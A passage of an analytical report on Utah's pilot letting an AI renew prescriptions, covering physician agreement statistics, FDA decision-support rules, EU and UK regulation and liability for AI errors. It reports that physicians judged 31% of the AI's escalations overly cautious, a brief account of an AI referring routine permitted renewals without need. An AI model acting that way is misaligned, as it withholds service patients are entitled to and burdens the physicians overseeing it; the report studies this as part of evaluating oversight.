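If doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. If the service grew to 50,000 renewals a year, up to 600 of them could be wrong. Another 1,000 reviews with no errors would lower the upper limit to 0.24%, or 120 wrong renewals a year.

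Those limits apply only to the mix of drugs that doctors reviewed. If patients requested all 192 drugs equally often, about 52 would not appear in 250 renewals. Real requests are probably concentrated on a few common drugs, so even more would be missing. Finding no errors in renewals of statins and hay fever tablets is not good evidence about renewals of blood thinners.

### The first five months

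The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second sided with the AI | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| **AI escalated the request** | **280** |
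| Physician judged the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Physician judged it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. Doctronic has publicly cited the 97%. But a second physician looked only at cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could raise the agreement figure but never lower it:

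agreement with either physician = a + (1 − a) × b

Here a is the share of renewals the first physician approved, and b is the share of the rest that the second approved. With a at 91% and b at about two-thirds, the result is 97%. If the second physician had approved none of the rest, the result would still have been 91%.

A fairer method would also send the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved. If the second physician had reviewed all the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, the same rate as the first, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which cases get a second review. The other 17% would not necessarily be dangerous, because doctors often disagree about whether they need more information.

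The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's failing kidneys, the physician and the AI could agree and both be wrong. If the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before reaching their own, automation bias may have raised the agreement further.

Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians time, but the newly approved cases would be ones the AI previously escalated. Physicians' agreement with the AI's earlier approvals is weak evidence about these cases, so the company should review them separately before it reduces oversight.

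Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies which rates the company must measure but sets no thresholds for moving to the next stage. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews a small set of psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician agreement rate above 98% for Legion's first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. If the state measures agreement the same way for both companies, neither 91% nor 97% would have been high enough for Doctronic to pass Legion's first stage.

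### What the later figures add

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The earlier figure of 72% may cover only requests that reached a decision. Other patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. A count of requests at each step would show how many people the service helps.

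In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns. If physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, that is about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%.

In the first stage, a doctor can stop an unsafe renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the third stage, all 13 would have gone through unless a pharmacist objected. A 10% sample would probably have included only one or two of them, and had a one in four chance of including none.

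The 13 cases may not have been very dangerous. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

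The company also reports no adverse events. But as long as doctors approve every renewal, this is evidence about the AI and its reviewers together, and can't show what would happen without review.

The state has begun its own review of the results, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. This improves on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, but its value depends on which cases the volunteers see and whether they can look beyond the information the AI collected.

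### The case for easier renewals

Doctronic and the state argue that patients miss doses because renewals are too hard to get. In its proposal, Doctronic notes that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that missed medication is linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

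The last figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including forgetfulness and side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his examples include patients who can't afford the drug, and a $4 renewal doesn't lower the drug's price. Three months after launch, the state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

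The stronger argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than people imagine. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring Doctronic to obtain every patient's full record would hold it to a stricter standard than several of these routes.

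The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's patients mostly have long-term illnesses, for which recent test results matter most. An emergency refill is also meant to last until the patient can reach a doctor, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days.

### The case for a doctor's reassessment

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the programme. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this review patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

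The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. This was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it doesn't support the later stages, in which physicians no longer approve every renewal. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

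*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A man who renews his lisinopril online instead may take the right tablets for years while his diabetes goes undiagnosed.

### What the AI does not know

In August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues published *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They found nothing in Doctronic's public materials showing that its system can access a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their central objection: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

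The objection is sound. The AI asks whether a patient has had the right blood tests, but she may answer yes without knowing that the result was abnormal. Surescripts shows which drugs she has received, but it doesn't reliably show that her kidney function has worsened, that she is pregnant or that a specialist told her last week to stop taking one of the drugs. A physician who reviews only the AI's summary can miss the same information.

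The agreement may create a similar gap for the patient's next doctor. It requires Doctronic to log the AI's decisions but exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

In May, the Office considered whether to require access to medical records. It recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record their reasons. The Office argued that requiring access would add little safety, because the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most.

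The Office's other proposals in the same memorandum weaken that argument. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the agreement's list. For three blood thinners on the list, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed that patients answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. A required test is a better safeguard than a question to the patient, as is the rule described earlier that blocks an order until someone enters a kidney result.

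The *JAMA Health Forum* article describes the renewals as a promising way to improve access, but only with strong oversight, open reporting and clear responsibility for errors. When it appeared in March, there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. The state has since published some results and started its own review, which partly addresses both criticisms. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor whom the State of Utah lists as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, told Marketplace that courts have not yet worked out who is responsible for errors in such renewals (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

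The article also calls the pre-launch evidence limited. Doctronic's proposal relies on a study of 500 urgent-care video or online consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, so the study is weak evidence about whether someone should keep taking a heart drug.

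### More pilots

Utah has expanded the experiment before settling these questions. Legion's agreement dates from April 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Legion's AI must immediately hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy.

In October, Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, which lasts a year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). The pilot has three stages of physician review.

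Acne creams are a fairly safe place to start, but writing a first prescription is harder than renewing one. With a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Nolla's AI has to get both right, so good results from Doctronic would not show that Nolla's system is safe.

In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) also names August AI among the companies with pilots and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. If these health systems share records, evaluators could find out what happened to patients after an AI decision. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, who will examine the clinical and technical side of new proposals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Their reviews address part of the licensing board's complaint, but decisions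 about real patients still need to be checked.

Doctronic has been slower to reduce review than it expected. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare later described the programme as still in its first stage. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October, and it could be extended once for up to a year. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

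### What would justify less review

The most useful figure would be the number of harmful renewals that doctors stop and nobody else would catch. To estimate it, Utah could have doctors who don't work for Doctronic review a random sample of the AI's approvals and escalations. They would have each patient's full record, including laboratory results, and would decide before seeing the AI's answer. A second doctor would review a random share of all these cases, including those where the first doctor and the AI agreed.

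The state should set pass marks in advance for each drug class. Doctors would need about 600 reviews with no unsafe renewals in each class to rule out an unsafe rate above 0.5%. For nine classes that is 5,400 reviews, more than twice the number of requests Doctronic received in nine months. But the state could reduce review in some classes before others, for example by letting doctors stop checking every hay fever renewal while they still approve each one for blood thinners.

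Utah also needs to know what happens to patients after their prescriptions are renewed. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of and review clinical outcomes once a year, but a patient who bleeds will probably go to a hospital that has no connection with the company. The state could compare hospital admissions, abnormal blood tests and gaps in treatment between Doctronic's patients and similar patients who renew in the usual way. Ideally, it would assign early access by lottery to make the comparison fairer.

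Benefits would be easier to detect than harms. Suppose 30% of patients normally run out of their drug and the service cuts this to 20%. By the formula in the previous section, a trial would need about 290 patients per group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. If the service doubled the rate of serious side effects from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 per group to detect the increase. A small trial could therefore show that fewer patients run out of their drug but fail to detect that twice as many have serious side effects.

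## What regulators require and who is liable

Utah could waive its own prescribing rules for Doctronic, but not federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Congress has exempted much clinical decision support software from US medical device law if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. The European Union and the United Kingdom have no equivalent exemption, but they also rely on clinicians to catch mistakes once the software is in use.

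### The US exemption for decision support

Software is normally a medical device in US law if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that definition. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA officials Danielle Faruq and Aneesh Deoras explain the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

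| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Uses one blood pressure reading | Reads an ECG |
| It works with medical information | Uses symptoms, test results and guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Lists treatment options in order of priority | Gives advice directly to patients |
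| It lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Shows the guideline and the patient's data behind each option | Raises an alarm for sepsis, which needs immediate action |

Most drug interaction and allergy alerts can qualify for the exemption, and so can some advice based on a regulated device's mistake. In the first section's invented case, the ECG machine was a regulated device, but once the doctor accepted its reading, "atrial fibrillation" became ordinary medical information in the record. The FDA's examples include software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart monitor report and lists treatments for it. An LLM assistant that did the same could be exempt, even though its advice would depend on the machine's reading being correct.

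### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the four conditions, and it reissued the new version on 29 January. Guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies when the agency intends to act.

The main change is that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device because it fails the third condition. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the change as a relaxation of that condition.

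The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition. The National Law Review explains that the FDA now considers urgency mostly under the fourth condition, together with how automated the software is. The change makes little difference for urgent tools, because the agency still thinks a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the advice.

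The FDA's paired examples show how small a difference can decide the matter:

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates it |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
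| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses one for back pain after an injury |
| Suggests one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings |

The last example on the left has a weakness, because a model that has overlooked a possible diagnosis will also present one answer with confidence. The assistant that suggested a kidney stone to the emergency doctor may have erred by rating a leaking aorta as highly improbable. Under enforcement discretion, the developer decides whether alternatives are improbable enough to leave out, and no regulator checks that judgement before sale.

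### A chance to review is not a review

The FDA recommends that exempt software give clinicians enough information to judge its advice. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, lists this information as the intended users and patients, the inputs, a plain description of how the developer built the software, the data behind it, and the results of validation studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, such as whether any data are missing or corrupted.

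That last recommendation is a good one, because in the enoxaparin example a doctor who saw "kidney result: Friday" beside the dose would have a reason to look for a newer result. But the condition concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, so a developer doesn't have to show that clinicians catch any particular share of errors. The guidance mentions only that some developers may need usability testing.

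The FDA recognizes automation bias, and Faruq and Deoras define it much as researchers do, including errors of commission and omission. They explain that the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. This supports treating emergency tools strictly, but having time doesn't guarantee that a doctor will review the advice well. Physicians in the earlier trial of planted errors had AI training and more than ten minutes per case, but still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

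Showing the basis of the advice can make physicians' errors more likely. In the CORA experiment, physicians gave up right answers far more often when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong one. When the advice leaves out a needed blood test, there is no recommendation whose basis the doctor could review.

There is still a case for the exemption. Clinicians did better on average with good AI advice than without it, and a full device review of every reference tool would delay useful products. Textbooks also contain errors, and no regulator approves them. The exemption's weakness is that it relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors but doesn't require anyone to measure how well they do so. The FDA could recommend testing whether clinicians catch planted errors, as evidence that software meets the fourth condition, much as it already recommends a summary of validation studies.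 A developer could run such a test with a few dozen clinicians.

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of working with developers and regulators on standards for how decision support tools attribute and evaluate their evidence.

### Duties on software the FDA regulates

A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell software that is regulated as a device, and a major change to the software can require a new application. Since 2022, US law has allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. A company might plan to retrain its mammogram software for a new scanner, as long as the software still detects 95% of cancers in a fixed set of test images. If the change stays within the plan, the company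 doesn't need to apply again.

This works best when the company controls the model. Many medical products run on another company's LLM, and that company may change it for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must investigate complaints and normally report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices within ten working days. US law has no general requirement that manufacturers keep measuring an AI device's accuracy in the hospitals that use it, although the FDA can demand studies of particular devices.

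The FDA is considering a different balance for generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions, including some about files of information that the developer of an underlying model could submit to the FDA and device makers could then rely on. The FDA took comments until 19 October.

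Under the paper's framework, risk depends on how strongly the software steers the user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and on the consequences of a wrong output, according to Covington (2026). The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

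That trade makes sense for rare errors, which no pre-market test is large enough to find, but it depends on monitoring that mostly doesn't exist yet. As described earlier, the reports the FDA already receives about AI devices often lack basic details. Those who would have to do the monitoring also disagree about it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. If the FDA accepts more uncertainty before sale, it should first settle who collects the evidence afterwards and who pays for it.

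### The FDA and AI that prescribes

Doctronic's AI fits the exemption poorly. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, and Doctronic's AI talks to the patient and decides on the renewal. As long as a physician approves each renewal, the company could argue that the AI only advises a professional. That argument would no longer hold in the third stage, when most renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

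In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen raised two legal questions about the Utah programme. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises them. The first is whether the FDA should review the system as a device before patients use it. The second concerns misbranding, a federal offence that can include supplying a prescription drug without a prescription from a licensed practitioner. A state can decide whom it licenses, but whether federal law treats an AI with a waiver as a licensed practitioner is a separate question.

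The FDA's discussion paper gives prescribing as an example at the fully autonomous end of its range. The agency therefore seems to regard AI prescribing as among the riskiest uses of generative AI, while leaving Utah's programme to the state. This puts Doctronic at risk, because later FDA leadership could stop leaving the programme to the state without any change in the law.

Some doctors want to ban AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 asks it to draft model legislation that would do this.

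### Health records, accreditation and state laws

Other US rules cover tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies with certified health record software to let users see information about the predictive AI they supply for decision support, including its purpose, the data used to train it and how the developer tested it. An AMA document on AI principles describes this rule and an anti-discrimination rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

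The information could help a hospital write its safety case, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read it. In December 2025 the federal government proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in rules for health records. A hospital that relies on the information should therefore require the supplier, by contract, to provide it.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, test tools locally, monitor them after launch, train staff and report AI safety events confidentially, including the steps that hospitals most often skip. The guidance covers the many tools that the FDA does not regulate, but it is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

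Some states require a clinician to review AI output:

- **Texas** has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations since September 2025 if they review the records it creates. They must also tell patients about the AI.
- **California** requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about their health, but waives it if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.
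- **California** also requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary.

The California disclaimer rule relies heavily on doctors catching errors when they review AI-written replies. Physicians missed most of the flawed drafts in the earlier simulation of replies to patients. Because the rule doesn't require a disclaimer once a doctor has read the reply, a patient could receive a dangerously wrong one with no warning that an AI wrote it. It would be safer to require the disclaimer whether or not a doctor has reviewed the reply.

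### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to medical AI. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment, and has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review. It puts most software that informs such decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The AI Act classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties.

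Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and tell the manufacturer. Under Article 72, the manufacturer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. It can do this as part of the monitoring the MDR already requires.

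These duties go further than US law, especially the duties on hospitals, which also go beyond the MDR because it mainly regulates manufacturers. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of AI errors that clinicians must catch. A manufacturer might try to satisfy Article 14 with a warning about automation bias and a training module, although the physicians in the planted-error trial were still vulnerable to wrong advice after training. Technical standards could close this gap by requiring manufacturers to test oversight with real users and planted errors.

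None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products under EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

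A dosing tool that needs a notified body therefore falls under the August 2028 date. A few health systems may face the earlier date, because the list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage. Systems already on sale when the duties begin generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to launch early, although an LLM product that changes often may soon lose this protection.

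The EU also considered moving medical devices out of the main part of the AI Act's high-risk regime, but the final text kept them under both the AI Act and the MDR, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's association, had argued for a single route through the MDR and objected that industrial AI was exempted while medical devices were not. It has a point about duplicated paperwork, but a single route would need to include the hospital's duties as well as the manufacturer's, since hospitals decide who reviews the output and how many cases each reviewer gets.

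### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, while Great Britain still uses rules derived from an older EU directive. Under those older rules, much decision support software has fallen into class I, the lowest class. Manufacturers can certify class I products themselves, so a tool may reach a hospital without independent assessment.

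The rules after sale are newer and stricter. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to run a monitoring system for each device, look for trends in the data and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The reporting duty covers indirect harm, which matters for decision support because it almost always harms patients through somebody else's decision. A doctor's approval of a dose doesn't by itself exempt the manufacturer from reporting.

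The MHRA is also studying which further rules AI needs. Its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, lets companies work with regulators on problems such as LLM hallucinations and drift. Companies can try out ways of producing evidence there, but taking part doesn't amount to approval for sale. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission advises the agency and can't change the law, so manufacturers and hospitals must follow the existing device rules until ministers or Parliament replace them. In England, health organisations must also have regard to DCB0129 and DCB0160, the safety standards described earlier.

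### One dosing tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an LLM tool that reads a patient's record and recommends a dose of enoxaparin for a clot in the leg. A doctor must approve each dose. The company says the tool is suitable for patients who don't need emergency treatment.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone independent review it before sale? | Possibly not, if only one dose is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review its basis | Yes, a notified body | Depends on its class; not if it is class I |
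| Who must monitor it? | Possibly nobody under device law; the manufacturer has duties if the FDA regulates it | The manufacturer, and also the hospital from August 2028 | The manufacturer; in England the hospital's safety case should cover monitoring too |
| What must somebody report? | Possibly nothing; deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions if the FDA regulates it | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days and within 10 for a death | Serious incidents, on a similar timetable |

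In the US, whether the tool is regulated as a device depends on the decision it supports. If it recommended an antidote for bleeding, it would be a regulated device because the decision is urgent. The FDA's antibiotic example suggests that a tool recommending a single drug can escape enforcement, but a tool that chooses a dose for someone whose kidneys are failing may not, because more than one option may be reasonable. A cautious company would ask the FDA before relying on the exemption.

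In all three places, the answer also depends on what the company intends the product to be used for. If the doctor asks a general-purpose chatbot for the dose, its developer may never have offered it as a medical product, and possibly none of these device duties would apply. The same wrong dose could then reach the patient with no one required to review the software or report the harm.

### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

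Liability law determines who pays for harm that device law fails to prevent. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonable physician and that this caused the injury. A state medical board can separately discipline the doctor or withdraw her licence.

In an April 2024 policy quoted by Ashoo, the boards' national federation says that a physician who uses AI "should be held accountable for any harms that occur." The policy accepts that she may be unable to explain how the AI reached its recommendation, but still expects her to justify her decision. The advantage is that the patient always has somebody to hold to account, and the doctor can examine the patient and reject the AI's recommendation. But the policy also holds her responsible for harms involving a model she didn't build, often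 didn't choose and may not have had time to check.

The AMA wants to divide responsibility. In late October 2026 it issued a framework that assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the association's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system is beyond their control. In November, as Bettelheim reports, the AMA adopted a policy that calls for new laws:

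| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended |
| AI companies | Adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of limitations and performance data |
| Hospitals, insurers and vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product |

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in placing liability on others. Its argument for doing so is strongest where the doctor has no choice of product or can't see that the AI used an incomplete set of laboratory results.

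The words "as intended" could weaken this protection, though, because developers usually intend a doctor to review the output. If a doctor approves a wrong dose without checking the kidney result, the developer can argue that she didn't use the tool as intended, and she could lose the protection. The US exemption makes this argument easier, because a company that wants to stay outside device law has to design its product for independent review, and can then use that design to blame the reviewer in court.

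Developers also protect themselves through contracts. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The court didn't hold the developer liable, because the software's licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Some contracts also include indemnification clauses, in which the customer promises to cover the supplier's losses. The AMA's framework targets those clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

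One Alabama case doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. EU law is moving the same way. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that go on sale after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people will be able to claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a contract can't remove that right.

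In the United States, a doctor's lawyer could use a result like that of the patient-message simulation, in which most physicians missed each error, to argue that a reasonable physician would have missed the error too. A court might reply that doctors should have done better. But if it accepted the argument and the developer's licence was also enforced, the patient would get nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

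### Does blaming the reviewer improve checking?

The little evidence available doesn't support the idea that liability makes doctors check more carefully. If liability did have that effect, the boards' position would protect patients even where it seems unfair. But in Liu and Wu's experiment, described earlier, telling physicians they were fully responsible made no difference to their accuracy, while a reminder at the moment they disagreed with the AI improved it.

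The same experiment should also worry the AMA, because physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the developers got fewer diagnoses right than any other group. The groups were small and nobody faced a real lawsuit, so this is weak evidence about what a change in the law would do. It is still a reason to pair any shift in liability with better prompts and protected time for review.

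Doctors already know they can be sued, so more blame may have little further effect. It can also lead to worse decisions, because a doctor who fears blame for following the AI may reject good advice or order unnecessary scans. Rejecting the AI doesn't necessarily protect her from liability either. An AMA brief on state policy treats liability for not using AI as an open question, alongside liability for using it.

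A better test for liability is who can prevent the most harm for a given effort. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 20,000 recommendations a year, of which 2% are wrong, and doctors catch 60% of the errors. Then 160 errors reach patients. If fear of lawsuits made doctors spend two more minutes on each recommendation and catch 70%, 40 fewer errors would reach patients, but the checks would take about 670 more hours of doctors' time. If the developer instead halved the error rate and doctors still caught 60%, 80 fewer would reach patients. The hospital could also help, for example by blocking recommendations when the patient has no recent kidney test result.

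These figures are invented, and for some errors the doctor is the cheapest safeguard. She can ask a patient about an allergy in seconds, while the developer may have no way to learn about it. Liability should therefore depend on the kind of error. A doctor should be liable for ignoring a clear warning on the screen, a developer for a model that gives the same wrong dose to thousands of patients, and a hospital for allowing a doctor one minute for a check that takes four.

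Blame can also keep others from learning about errors. A doctor who reports that she approved a wrong AI recommendation gives a future plaintiff evidence against her. If she quietly corrects the order, the hospital never counts the error, and the next doctor gets the same wrong recommendation. Confidential reporting of the kind the Joint Commission recommends would lower her legal risk, but a voluntary scheme can't show how many errors go unreported.
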